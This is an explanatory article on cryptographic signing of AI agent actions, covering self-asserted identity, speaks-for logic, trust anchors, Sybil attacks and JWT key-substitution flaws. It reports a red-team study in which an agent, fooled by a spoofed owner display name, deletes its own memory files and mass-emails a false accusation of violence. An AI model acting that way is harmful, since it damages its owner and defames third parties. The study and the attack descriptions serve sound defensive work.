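# Cryptographic signatures for AI agent actions, and whether they can be verified without trusting the signer's claim of identity

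## What a signature on an agent's action proves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, such as sending requests, calling tools, editing files or placing orders. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator runs it and controls the machines it runs on, and may be the owner or a hosting company. The verifier is whoever receives one of the agent's actions and has to decide what to conclude from it. When a bookshop's agent sends an order to a publisher, the publisher is the verifier and wants to know whether the order really comes from the bookshop.

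A common proposal is for agents to attach a digital signature to everything they do. Little agent traffic is signed so far. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services, which defines no signing. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, 99.4 percent of which had no cryptographic identity check, no message signing and no protection against replayed messages. Sharif ran the survey and also advocates signing as the remedy, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a figure of this kind is to be expected when the protocol doesn't define signing.

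### How a signature scheme works

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976. Each user has a key pair: a private key, which the user keeps secret and signs with, and a public key, which the user can hand to anyone and which serves only for checking. Cryptographers now describe a signature scheme as three algorithms, and Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, give the standard definition:

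- KeyGen takes a security parameter (a number that sets how hard the scheme should be to break), draws random bits, and returns a private key sk and a public key pk.
- Sign(sk, m) takes the private key and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- Verify(pk, m, σ) takes the public key, the message and a candidate signature, and returns 1 for valid or 0 for invalid.

The scheme is correct if Verify(pk, m, Sign(sk, m)) = 1 for every key pair that KeyGen can produce and every message, apart from a negligible chance of failure. Verify takes a public key, a message and a signature, and none of these inputs is a name. A public key is just a string of bits. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, it is 32 bytes long and a signature is 64. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) includes worked examples for testing code. In one of them, the public key begins 3d4017c3 and the signature on a one-byte message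 begins 92a009a9. Nobody could tell from either string who generated the keys.

Most schemes also rely on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given digest, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. Some algorithms sign the digest instead of the message, while Ed25519 takes the whole message and hashes it internally. In both cases, if one character of the message changes, the verifier computes an unrelated digest and the old signature fails verification.

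The security property that matters is unforgeability. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) defined it as a game in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, and their definition is still in use. The attacker knows the victim's public key and may ask the victim to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on any message the victim never signed, even gibberish. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

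This is a strong guarantee, but it does not cover two cases. The game fixes the public key in advance, so it excludes a person who signs with some other key. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that getting the real signer to sign a message does not count as forgery. They had in mind a notary, who signs more or less arbitrary documents on demand. An agent that reads text from strangers and signs whatever actions result is in much the same position.

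### The Harbour Books order

Suppose a bookshop, Harbour Books, runs a purchasing agent that orders 40 copies of a title from a publisher, Lyle Press, at 12 euros each. The order m contains the title, quantity, price, delivery address, order number and a name field that reads "Harbour Books purchasing agent". The agent signs the whole order with the private key sk, computing σ = Sign(sk, m), and sends m and σ. Lyle Press already has Harbour Books' public key pk, so it computes Verify(pk, m, σ) and gets 1 (valid). If someone had changed 40 copies to 400 in transit, the result would have been 0 (invalid).

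Now an impostor wants 40 books at Harbour Books' expense. Breaking Ed25519 is out of reach, and so is the agent's private key, but the impostor needs neither:

1. The impostor runs KeyGen and gets a fresh key pair (sk′, pk′), which takes a fraction of a second.
2. The impostor writes an order m′ for 40 copies at 12 euros, puts "Harbour Books purchasing agent" in the name field, and gives a delivery address of its own.
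3. It computes σ′ = Sign(sk′, m′).
4. It sends Lyle Press the order, the signature and the public key pk′, described as the key of the Harbour Books purchasing agent.

If Lyle Press checks the order with the key attached to it, Verify(pk′, m′, σ′) returns 1, because correctness holds for every key pair that KeyGen returns, whoever ran KeyGen. σ′ is a genuine signature by the holder of sk′, so the software is working correctly and nobody has forged a signature.

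NIST describes this situation in its standard, warning that without assurance of who owns the key pair, forging a signature comes down to falsely claiming an identity. Its example is a person who makes a consistent key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. Sharif likewise says that an agent signing with a key it generated itself at runtime gives the verifier no basis for accepting its claim. The name in the order is a self-asserted identity, meaning that the signer supplied it and nobody else has confirmed it. The signature can mislead because it covers the name field, which protects the name from later alteration but does not show whether it was true when the impostor typed it.

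Asking the impostor for more signatures does not help either. If Lyle Press sent a random number and asked for it back signed under pk′, the impostor could sign it. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a companion to the federal standard, lists assurance that the owner of a key pair possesses the private key separately from assurance of the owner's identity. The impostor can provide the first whenever asked. NIST uses "verification" for the mathematical check and "validation" for that check together with the assurances. Until a verifier has adequate assurance of identity, NIST calls the sender only the "claimed signatory".

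### Five conclusions a verifier may want

Lyle Press might want to conclude any of five things from a signed order: that nobody altered it, that the same key holder as before sent it, that Harbour Books sent it, that Harbour Books' purchasing program produced it, or that Harbour Books had authorised the purchase. These conclusions need different evidence. They are easy to confuse because all five are true of an honest order from a well-run agent, but only some are true of the impostor's order.

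A valid signature supports the conclusion that the message has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. An interceptor who wants to turn 40 copies into 400 can strip off the agent's signature, change the number, and sign the result with a new key. If Lyle Press accepts whatever key arrives with the order, the altered order will pass verification. The signature therefore protects against tampering only if Lyle Press has the right key for the agent.

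Continuity is the conclusion that the same key holder is behind two messages. To reach it, Lyle Press needs only the signature and its own record of the earlier key. If today's order verifies under the key that signed last month's, then someone able to use the same private key signed both. This is useful even without a name, since a customer who has paid for ten orders under one key has earned some credit under that key. But the impostor could pay for ten small orders and then not pay for a large one, and none of the signatures would connect the key to Harbour Books. Two different keys also don't imply two different parties. The threat list in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, includes an adversary who runs a swarm of agents, each with its own valid identity.

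A signature also doesn't prove that the signer sent the order. Anyone who copies Monday's order can send it again on Tuesday, and the signature will still verify. Signers usually guard against this by including a single-use number and a time limit, so that Lyle Press can refuse repeated or expired orders.

The signature does not prove that a named party sent the order. Lyle Press also needs a binding, meaning evidence that the key pk belongs to Harbour Books, and this evidence must come from somewhere other than the order itself. The rule that lets a verifier treat a key's statements as those of a named party does not apply to an impostor's key, because the binding is missing.

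The signature also does not identify the software. Sign takes a private key and a message, and its output does not depend on which program called it. Harbour Books' operator could replace the model behind the agent, or an employee could manually sign an order with the agent's key, and Lyle Press would still see a valid signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* treats model swapping as a separate threat, in which the agent keeps its identity while an altered or malicious model runs behind it.

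An agent can produce a valid signature for an action it was not authorised to take. Suppose Lyle Press has established that the order came from Harbour Books' own agent, running the intended program. Harbour Books may still have capped the agent at 300 euros an order. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives three ways for an agent to exceed its authority: using a permission nobody granted, spending over its budget, and carrying on after its mandate has expired. In each case the agent signs with its proper key, so every signature verifies. The same holds if a stranger uses text that the agent reads to make it place the order, an attack known as prompt injection.

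Sharif's framework makes a similar division, into identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust. It emphasises evidence, which Sharif defines as an artefact that anyone can verify without relying on the honesty of whoever produced it. Sharif's example is a signed hash of a request and its response, chained to earlier records. Anyone can verify from such an artefact that certain bytes existed and that a certain key signed them, but not that the contents are true. The impostor's order would count as evidence in this sense, because anyone can check it and nobody can alter it undetected, even though the name in it is false.

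### Names that the signer fills in

Existing tools for signing agent actions show the same division. Signet is an open-source library that gives an agent an Ed25519 key pair and produces a signed record, called a receipt, for each tool call. *How I Built Cryptographic Signing for Every AI Agent Tool Call*, by Signet's developer, willamhou, includes a sample receipt dated 29 March 2026. It records a call to a tool that opens an issue on GitHub, the call's parameters and their hash, a timestamp, a random value to prevent replay, and the signer's public key, name ("demo-bot") and owner ("willamhou"). The signature covers all of these fields. Before signing, the library puts the record into a canonical form, because two programs can write the same fields in a different order and so produce different bytes.

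willamhou is candid about the signer block. Under the heading of things Signet does not do yet, the developer writes that signer identity is self-asserted: the agent sets the name and owner fields, and no external registry exists to confirm that "demo-bot" belongs to "willamhou". The sample code makes clear how little stands in the way. A programmer creates a signing agent by calling a function with two pieces of text, the agent's name and its owner, and nothing stops the impostor from typing "Harbour Books" as the second. A later README, for version 0.11 of Prismer-AI's *signet*, still lists the owner's control of the key among the things the library does not prove, with an identity registry planned. The same README advertises receipts that anyone can verify offline with only the public key. That is accurate for the mathematical check, and it leaves open how the verifier came by the public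 key.

An unrelated project, also named signet, has the same limitation. According to its security notes, owner identity is "caller-asserted, not authenticated", and the project accepts the request headers carrying the owner and the agent's identifier without verifying them.

Signet's first version had no check on the receiving side. The second post, willamhou's *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent?*, describes a check added later, in which the server compares the signing key with a list of trusted keys drawn up by its administrator. Signet's package page shows server code that tests two results separately: "ok" reports whether the receipt passed the checks, and "trusted" reports whether the signer is anchored in the server's own trust settings. The impostor's order could get the first result but not the second. This design is sound, but the administrator has to find out some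 other way which key belongs to Harbour Books before adding it to the list.

An experiment in *Agents of Chaos* shows what happens when a verifier relies on a name alone. The verifier was an agent, and no signatures were used. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents on isolated virtual machines using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging. The agents had email accounts and shell access, and could use the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner called Chris.

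A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, still belonged to the earlier requester, and refused again. The researcher kept the false name and opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. There, Ash accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as sufficient proof of identity and began preparing a system shutdown on request. On further instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

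After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to pose as Chris and falsely warned Ash that a named man was about to commit violence. The researcher told Ash to spread the warning as widely as possible, so Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed only because its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

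Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not estimate failure rates, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often. They add that several researchers had tried to spoof the owner and failed before one succeeded. In the shared channel, Ash had an identifier that Discord had assigned and the researcher could not edit, and an earlier message to compare it with. In the private channel, the identifier was presumably the same, but Ash had no earlier record to compare it with and relied on the one field that the sender controlled.

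Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can still compare IDs in a new channel. They note that this works only on platforms that provide such an ID. They also distinguish identity that a person merely presents from identity grounded in cryptography. A signature would have provided that grounding only if Ash already had Chris's public key. If Ash had accepted whatever key came with the request, the researcher could have generated one, labelled it "Chris", and signed the instruction to delete the files.

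## When a key can be said to speak for a name

Lyle Press needs a rule for getting from "this key signed the order" to "Harbour Books placed the order". Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) supplied one in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, which sets out a small logic for working out who is responsible for a message that reaches a computer over a network. At Digital Equipment Corporation, the computer maker where they worked, 50 researchers used a system based on the logic every day. Lampson and his colleagues had people at workstations in mind, but nothing in the logic depends on that, and it fits an agent's signed order equally well.

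### "Says" and "speaks for"

The logic deals with principals and statements. A principal is anything that can count as the source of a statement: a person, a company, a machine, a program or a key. Two kinds of statement matter here:

- A says s, meaning that principal A supports the statement s.
- A ⇒ B, read "A speaks for B", meaning that whenever A says something, a verifier may treat B as having said it too.

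Lampson and colleagues use "says" as a technical term. "A says s" means only that the verifier can proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A did not utter it or was not present. A computer receives statements directly only from channels, never from people or companies. A channel can be a wire from a terminal, a network address, or a public key whose signatures the computer can check. If K is the public key of Harbour Books' agent and Verify(K, m, σ) returns 1, Lyle Press may write down "K says m". Cryptography contributes nothing beyond that statement, which the logic assumes rather than derives from the secrecy of keys or the strength of algorithms.

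The remaining work falls to the arrow. Lampson and colleagues define A ⇒ B by the equation A = A ∧ B, which they label P7. Here A ∧ B is a joint principal that says exactly those things that A and B both say. If A is the same principal as "A and B together", A can never say anything without B saying it as well. From this they get P8, in which the symbol ⊃ stands for "implies":

(A ⇒ B) ⊃ ((A says s) ⊃ (B says s))

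For the proof, suppose A ⇒ B and A says s. By the definition of ⇒, A equals A ∧ B. Equal principals say the same things, so A ∧ B says s. B says whatever A ∧ B says, so B says s.

The "speaks for" relation holds in one direction only. If the agent's key speaks for Harbour Books, an order signed with the key counts as Harbour Books' order, but a letter from the shop's director does not count as a statement by the key. The relation is also transitive, so if a key speaks for an employee and the employee speaks for a department, the key speaks for the department.

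A verifier also needs a way to learn new arrows. The handoff axiom, P10, provides it:

(A says (B ⇒ A)) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)

In words, if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. The principal making the statement must also be the one on the right of the arrow, while B can be anyone. Lampson and colleagues justify the axiom by pointing out that B could ask A to repeat each of B's statements. Appointing B has the same effect, provided that A is competent and reachable.

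Often Harbour Books itself is not on the line to make the appointment, and some other principal makes it on the shop's behalf. The handoff rule, P11, covers this case:

((A′ ⇒ A) ∧ (A′ says (B ⇒ A))) ⊃ (B ⇒ A)

If A′ already speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. This theorem needs no new assumption, because P8 turns "A′ says (B ⇒ A)" into "A says (B ⇒ A)", and P10 then gives B ⇒ A.

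### Why the impostor's claim adds nothing

Write K′ for the impostor's public key. The impostor's order carries the shop's name as well as the request for books, so it amounts to two statements:

K′ says (K′ ⇒ Harbour)

K′ says (40 copies at 12 euros, to this address)

Lyle Press has checked the signature, so it can accept both lines as they stand. It would like to conclude that Harbour says (40 copies at 12 euros), and P8 would allow this if K′ ⇒ Harbour. To get that arrow from P10, Lyle Press needs a different line:

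Harbour says (K′ ⇒ Harbour)

The line Lyle Press holds has K′ on the left, where P10 requires Harbour. P8 would replace K′ with Harbour only if K′ ⇒ Harbour were already known, which is what Lyle Press is trying to find out. P11 fails too, because its first premise is also K′ ⇒ Harbour when K′ is both the appointer and the appointee.

No derivation, however long or clever, can get from K′ says (K′ ⇒ Harbour) to K′ ⇒ Harbour, because the first can be true and the second false while every axiom holds. In a toy model with two principals, Harbour says exactly the true statements and K′ says every statement, true or false. The logic's axioms about statements and principals all hold in this model. P10 holds for Harbour because whatever Harbour says is true, and it holds for K′ because K′ says whatever any principal says, so every principal speaks for it. K′ says (K′ ⇒ Harbour), since it says everything,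 but K′ ⇒ Harbour is false because K′ says false statements and Harbour does not.

P10 gives the impostor power only over its own key. The impostor can appoint other keys to speak for K′. It can even sign "Harbour ⇒ K′", and Lyle Press may accept that, since it means only that Harbour Books' statements count as the impostor's too. To charge books to Harbour Books, the impostor needs the reverse, "K′ ⇒ Harbour".

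The impostor's message has a legitimate counterpart in *SDSI* (Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure), a proposal by Rivest and Lampson (1996) for managing public keys. Every principal in SDSI publishes an "auto-certificate", signed with the key it describes. It has fields for names, a postal address, a telephone number, an email address and a photograph. Rivest and Lampson warn that no third party vouches for this information and that nobody should trust it without corroboration. The impostor could fill in every field with Harbour Books' details, including a photograph of its shopfront.

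### An issuer that speaks for Harbour Books

Suppose the book trade keeps a register of companies. The register checks who controls a key and then signs a certificate, which is a signed statement by an issuer that a key belongs to a name. Write R for the register's public key. Lyle Press can now reason as follows:

1. R ⇒ Harbour. Lyle Press assumes this.
2. R says (K ⇒ Harbour). Lyle Press checks the register's signature on the certificate.
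3. K says m. Lyle Press checks the agent's signature on the order.
4. Harbour says (K ⇒ Harbour), by P8 from lines 1 and 2.
5. K ⇒ Harbour, by P10 from line 4.
6. Harbour says m, by P8 from lines 3 and 5.

The impostor can easily sign an order under K′, but it also needs a certificate in which R says (K′ ⇒ Harbour). To get one, it has to deceive the register, corrupt it or steal its key. Anyone checking the order therefore no longer has to rely on the signer's own claim to be Harbour.

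For this, Lyle Press has to believe that R ⇒ Harbour, which means that anything signed under R counts as Harbour Books' own statement. Lampson and colleagues concede that this may look too strong, but argue that it only describes the power an issuer already has. The register could generate a new key pair, certify the new key as Harbour Books', and sign orders with it. Lyle Press would go through the same six lines and conclude that Harbour Books had ordered the books. In *Authentication in the Taos Operating System*, Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, who built the logic into a working operating system, accept that trusting a certification authority means believing that its key speaks for any principal.

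Lyle Press might ask for evidence that R ⇒ Harbour. A chamber of commerce with key C could sign the statement that R speaks for Harbour, and P11 would then yield R ⇒ Harbour, provided that C ⇒ Harbour. Each use of the rule replaces one unproved link with another. Since a proof has a finite number of lines, some link between a key and Harbour Books must be assumed. Security engineers use the term trust anchor for a key or source that a verifier accepts without further proof.

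In the 1992 system, each verifier was its own trust anchor. Names were arranged in a tree, with paths such as /dec/burrows and /mit/clark, and each authority in the tree certified its neighbours. A user called Burrows began by believing only that his own public key spoke for his own name. To authenticate Clark at MIT, he followed four certificates, up from himself to dec and the root, then down to mit and clark. He still had to trust others, because by signing the first certificate himself he accepted dec's key as an authority on other people's names. Two verifiers can also hold the same certificates and correctly reach different conclusions, because they start from different keys. Clark, starting from his own key, would not accept any of the four certificates Burrows used, and needed others issued in the opposite direction.

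*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) places such assumptions in the verifier's access-control list, its own record of who may do what. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) is a certificate design that absorbed SDSI's treatment of names. Its certificates pass power from one key to another, and that power originates in the verifier's list. An entry in the list can have the same content as a certificate, but it has no issuer or signature because it never leaves the verifier's machine. The paper's two examples are the root keys in a web browser and the file of authorised keys in a Unix user's home directory. An administrator's list of trusted keys for a server receiving Signet requests serves the same purpose.

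A trust anchor does not have to be an issuer. Rivest's *SPKI/SDSI 2.0* lists two ways to obtain the right public key: directly from its owner, or indirectly in a signed message from a trusted certification agent. If a buyer from Lyle Press visits the shop and copies the key from the manager's screen, Lyle Press can assume K ⇒ Harbour without using the register. It then relies on the buyer having found the right shop and manager. Either way, Lyle Press can avoid relying on the signer's word for the name on an order, but it must rely on someone else's word or its own observation instead.

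The logic at least makes the assumption visible. Lampson and colleagues note that every decision to grant access comes with a formal proof, whose premises are statements received on channels or assumptions made by the verifier. The verifier's software can write the whole proof into its audit log. If Harbour Books later disputed an order, Lyle Press could produce the six-line proof and show that it had taken only the register's authority on trust.

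### When the handoff axiom is too generous

In a footnote, Lampson and colleagues say that they adopt P10 for simplicity, that it would be better to assume only some instances of it, and that the general axiom is too powerful when A represents a group.

The convention that each member speaks for the group would let any member admit anyone. Suppose Lyle Press gives a discount to an association of independent booksellers, and Harbour Books is a member, so that Harbour ⇒ Association. If Harbour Books signs a statement that a new key speaks for the association, then by P11 it does, even though nobody at the association admitted the key's holder. SDSI avoids this by giving a group no key and letting no principal speak for it. Only the group's owner can change its definition, and a member only presents evidence of membership.

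An agent's key raises the same problem. If K ⇒ Harbour holds without limit, the agent can sign "X ⇒ Harbour" for any key X, and by P11 Lyle Press must then treat X as Harbour Books. An attacker who used prompt injection to get the agent to sign that statement could then act in the company's name, which is worth far more than a single shipment of books. Lampson and colleagues propose a qualified arrow, for which P8 holds only for certain statements. In their examples, one principal speaks for another only on requests to read, or only about one file. They also suggest letting a key speak for a principal in a particular role. If K speaks for Harbour Books only on book orders, its signature on a statement about other keys has no effect. Most of the danger comes from certificates that bind an agent's key to the bare company name, and issuers can avoid it by limiting the certificate to a role or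 to certain statements.

### Identifiers computed from keys

Some identifiers appear not to need an anchor. Anybody can compute a self-certifying identifier from a public key, so a verifier can check ownership without an issuer. SDSI is based on this idea. Its principals are public keys, and Rivest and Lampson say that their system does not require the notion of an individual. Ellison and colleagues argue that a public key, or a collision-free hash of it, is a globally unique identifier that no registry has to assign. They reason that private keys are unique if key generation works properly, and that each public key corresponds to one private key and so to one keyholder.

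A current version is did:key, a kind of decentralized identifier, or DID, developed around the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. According to the W3C Credentials Community Group, a did:key identifier is the prefix "did:key:" followed by an encoding of the key's type and raw bytes. For an Ed25519 key, the encoded part always starts with z6Mk. The verifier decodes the public key from the identifier and checks the signature, without looking anything up.

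The logic shows why this needs no issuer. When the name is the key itself, the verifier needs to prove only K ⇒ K. By definition this means K = K ∧ K, which is true of every principal, since "K and K together" says just what K says. Lyle Press can therefore prove the binding from the axioms alone. But it can prove K′ ⇒ K′ for the impostor's key in the same way, and the impostor can compute a valid did:key identifier for K′. Because the proof works for every key, it cannot distinguish Harbour Books' key from the impostor's.

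A self-certifying identifier therefore establishes continuity, but it doesn't connect the key to anything outside the identifier. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (Reed, Sporny and colleagues, 2021) describes a DID as identifying whatever subject its controller chooses. With did:key, the controller is the keyholder, so the keyholder's announcement that the identifier stands for Harbour Books is another self-asserted claim of identity.

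Even the continuity is fragile with did:key. Because the identifier contains the key, the keyholder cannot replace the key without changing the identifier, or deactivate the identifier after a theft. The Credentials Community Group strongly discourages using did:key for interactions that last weeks to months, and recommends long-lived use only where there is high confidence that hardware isolates the private key. An agent that spent a year building a good payment record under a did:key identifier would lose that record if it changed its key. A thief who had copied the key could keep using the record.

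SDSI gives keys meaning through local names. Each principal chooses its own names for the keys it deals with, so Lyle Press might label K "harbour" while another publisher labels it with an account number. Names can also be linked. If Lyle Press calls a key "bob", then "bob's alice" denotes whichever key Bob calls "alice". The signer has no say in what Lyle Press calls it. Rivest and Lampson insist that a person should decide by hand which key to accept under which name, because the evidence needs judgement. They expected a typical user to do this perhaps 5 to 20 times and to use linked names for all other keys. A purchasing department could manage that, but it is harder to see how an agent that meets hundreds of unfamiliar services a day could, unless it relies heavily on a few well-connected principals. SDSI also allowed for such principals, with "special roots" such as VeriSign, whose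 names would refer to the same keys for everybody.

Ellison and colleagues question whether a verifier needs the name at all. They argue that decisions about a keyholder almost never depend on how the name is spelled. A name is useful as an index to what the verifier already knows about somebody, and the verifier knows nothing about a stranger met online. SPKI therefore attaches permissions directly to keys. Lampson and colleagues had mentioned a similar arrangement for numbered bank accounts and motorway toll accounts, where the owner is identified by a public key agreed when the account was opened. If somebody deposits 500 euros with Lyle Press under K, Lyle Press can safely fill orders up to that amount without knowing who the depositor is. Ellison and colleagues add that a record linking the key to a name can still exist for lawyers and investigators, and that corrupting this record would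 not let an attacker past the access control.

This works well for prepaid orders but less well for the original Harbour Books order, where the publisher ships first and invoices later. There the name is part of the decision, because Lyle Press is extending credit and relies on being able to collect from a particular company. Even in the prepaid case, the permission has a source, which is the entry Lyle Press made in its own records when it received the money.

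### One party, many keys

Because keys are easy to generate, one party can hold any number of self-certifying identifiers. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that without a central authority, a verifier has no practical way to prevent this. Douceur was concerned with peer-to-peer systems, which protect data by copying it to several machines belonging to strangers. If those machines are actually one machine under several names, the copies give no protection. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

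Douceur assumes that participants know each other only through messages and have no trusted agency to consult. An identity is anything that persists from one message to the next, and his standard example is a hash of a public key. He also assumes that nobody can break the cryptography and that every message from an honest participant reaches all the others within a bounded time. The delivery assumption is more favorable to the defenders than a real network would be, which makes the negative result stronger.

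Under these assumptions, two strangers can prove that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A verifier could, for example, send each of them a random number y and demand, within a time limit, values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work. Douceur then proves four limits on tests of this kind:

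- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can hold ρ identities, rounded down. If the puzzle is easy enough for a phone, a server as powerful as 50 phones can pass as 50 participants.
- If the verifier tests newcomers one after another, there is no limit at all, because the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test.
- If the verifier accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q colluding attackers can introduce as many false identities as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to create the missing vouchers.
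- If honest participants carry out their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can obtain one identity for every q honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of 10 vouchers, that makes 100 identities.

This kind of defence would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous testing across the whole system, and more participants vouching for an identity than there are faulty participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. They look no more realistic for agents, which run on anything from a laptop to a data centre and join at different times.

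Some systems that seem to work without an authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur's example is CFS, a cooperative storage system that identified each machine partly by a hash of its internet address. This made false identities harder to create, but only because a central body, ICANN, controlled the allocation of addresses. A proposed privacy feature in the next version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection without any change to CFS.

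To solve the problem, an authority must give each party only one identity, as well as certify names correctly. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and that in practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive. Ellison and colleagues observed in 1999 that anybody could replace one certified name with another by switching certification authorities. So Lyle Press can learn from the trade register that K belongs to Harbour Books, but not whether the same owners also trade under three other registered names.

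The best reply to Douceur is that many verifiers don't need to count parties. The theorem is about whether identities belong to distinct parties, and an attacker gains from extra identities only where the verifier gives something to each new one. If Lyle Press ships only against payment, a customer with 1,000 keys still has to pay for every order. Extra keys don't help under SPKI either, because a new key has no permissions until someone grants them. One party may also have innocent reasons to hold many keys, as when a chain of bookshops gives each branch's agent its own. The reply seems right for payments and explicit permissions, but it fails for free trials, votes, customer ratings and first orders on credit, because these give something of value to each new identity.

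Making identities harder to obtain helps somewhat in those cases. Douceur notes that if a system can survive a fraction φ of bad identities, and each attacker can create g of them, it can survive a fraction φ/g of bad participants, which may be enough for some purposes. Lyle Press could apply the same idea by asking for a deposit with each new key. If the deposit were 20 euros and a first order came with 100 euros of credit, an attacker could still make 80 euros per key by defaulting, and could repeat this with as many keys as it could pay deposits for.

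## How the verifier finds the right key

Lyle Press needs an agent's public key to check its signature, and an order may be the first contact it has with that agent. The easiest place to get the key is the order itself, which can include the key or a pointer to it, such as the address of a web page that lists it.

This is safe as long as Lyle Press gets the name from somewhere other than the order. Suppose an order arrives with a key attached, and Lyle Press finds the same key in its customer records under "Harbour Books". It can check the signature with the attached copy, because the name came from its own records. If the key isn't in those records, Lyle Press can't name the signer, even if the signature is valid. Using an attached certificate from the trade register is also safe. Lyle Press can be deceived if it takes both the key and the name from the order, as in the impostor's case.

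### Tokens that supply their own key

Programmers have made this mistake with JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format that web services use for signed statements about who a user is or what a program may do. A signed JWT has a header, a set of claims and a signature. The claims can include an issuer ("iss") and a subject ("sub"). The header holds instructions for checking the signature: the algorithm ("alg"), a label for the key ("kid"), and sometimes the public key itself ("jwk") or the address of a set of keys ("jku").

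Before version 0.11.0, Cisco's open-source library node-jose checked tokens with whatever key it found in the header. An attacker could remove a token's signature, put a new public key in the header, and sign the token again with the matching private key. The library accepted the result, so the attacker could write any issuer and subject into the claims, just as the impostor typed "Harbour Books" into the order. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the flaw on 4 January 2018 as *CVE-2018-0114 Detail*.

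NVD attributes the flaw to node-jose following the standard for signed JSON, which allows a header to carry a key. This seems to blame the standard a little too much, because a recipient can safely read a key from the header if it then checks that the key is one it already accepts for the issuer, and node-jose skipped that check.

The "jku" field can fail in the same way. The attacker publishes a key on its own server and puts that server's address in the header. The recipient connects to that address and downloads the attacker's key. Encrypting the connection and authenticating the server don't prevent this, because the attacker chose the server.

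*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), an August 2026 draft meant to replace the 2020 edition, gives the rule that prevents both attacks. If a token names an issuer, the recipient must check that the key belongs to that issuer and reject the token if it does not. The draft leaves the method to each application but offers an example from OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. In OAuth, the issuer's name is a web address. The recipient uses it to find a metadata document, which gives the address of the issuer's keys. Because the recipient finds the keys through the issuer's name, the token's header only has to indicate which of those keys to use.

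The rule applies only to tokens that contain an issuer claim. Sheffer and colleagues also warn developers that attackers may supply the values of certain header fields. They list "kid", "jku" and "x5u", which holds a certificate's address, but not "jwk", the field behind the node-jose flaw. A developer whose tokens have no issuer claim would have to notice the danger of "jwk" without help.

An attacker can also use the header to make a recipient apply the wrong algorithm. Some libraries accepted a token without checking any signature if its header gave the algorithm as "none". Other libraries were vulnerable when an attacker changed the header from RS256, an ordinary signature scheme, to HS256, which uses one shared secret to both make and check the code on a message. These libraries then used the issuer's public key as the shared secret, and since everybody has that key, anyone could compute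 a code that passed. Sheffer and colleagues require the recipient to decide beforehand which algorithms it permits for each issuer.

Following a stranger's pointer is also risky because the recipient's server makes a web request to an address that an attacker may have picked, and that address may lead back inside the recipient's own network. In an example from Sheffer and colleagues, the attacker supplies a key address on its own domain and sets the domain to resolve to 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. The server then fetches a file from its own machine. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery. The usual defence is a list of permitted addresses, but a list does not suit a publisher that wants orders from bookshops it has never dealt with.

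### A signed request in Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for that situation. Websites have mostly recognised automated visitors by the User-Agent header, a line of text that any program can copy, or by internet address, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify a signature on each request instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted on 1 September 2026, narrows an existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, to the needs of automated clients. They want websites to be able to recognise a returning party without any prior arrangement.

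Suppose Harbour Books publishes its agent's public key on its domain, harbourbooks.example, and the agent requests a page from lylepress.example. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must include either the host name it is addressing or the full address of the page.
2. It adds four parameters: the time of signing, an expiry time, a tag reading "web-bot-auth", and an identifier for the key, called keyid.
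3. It writes the chosen parts and the parameters out as lines of text, in a fixed format, and signs the text.
4. It sends the request with three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the address where Harbour Books publishes its keys, Signature-Input lists the signed parts and the parameters, and Signature holds the signature. The signature must also cover the agent's entry in Signature-Agent.
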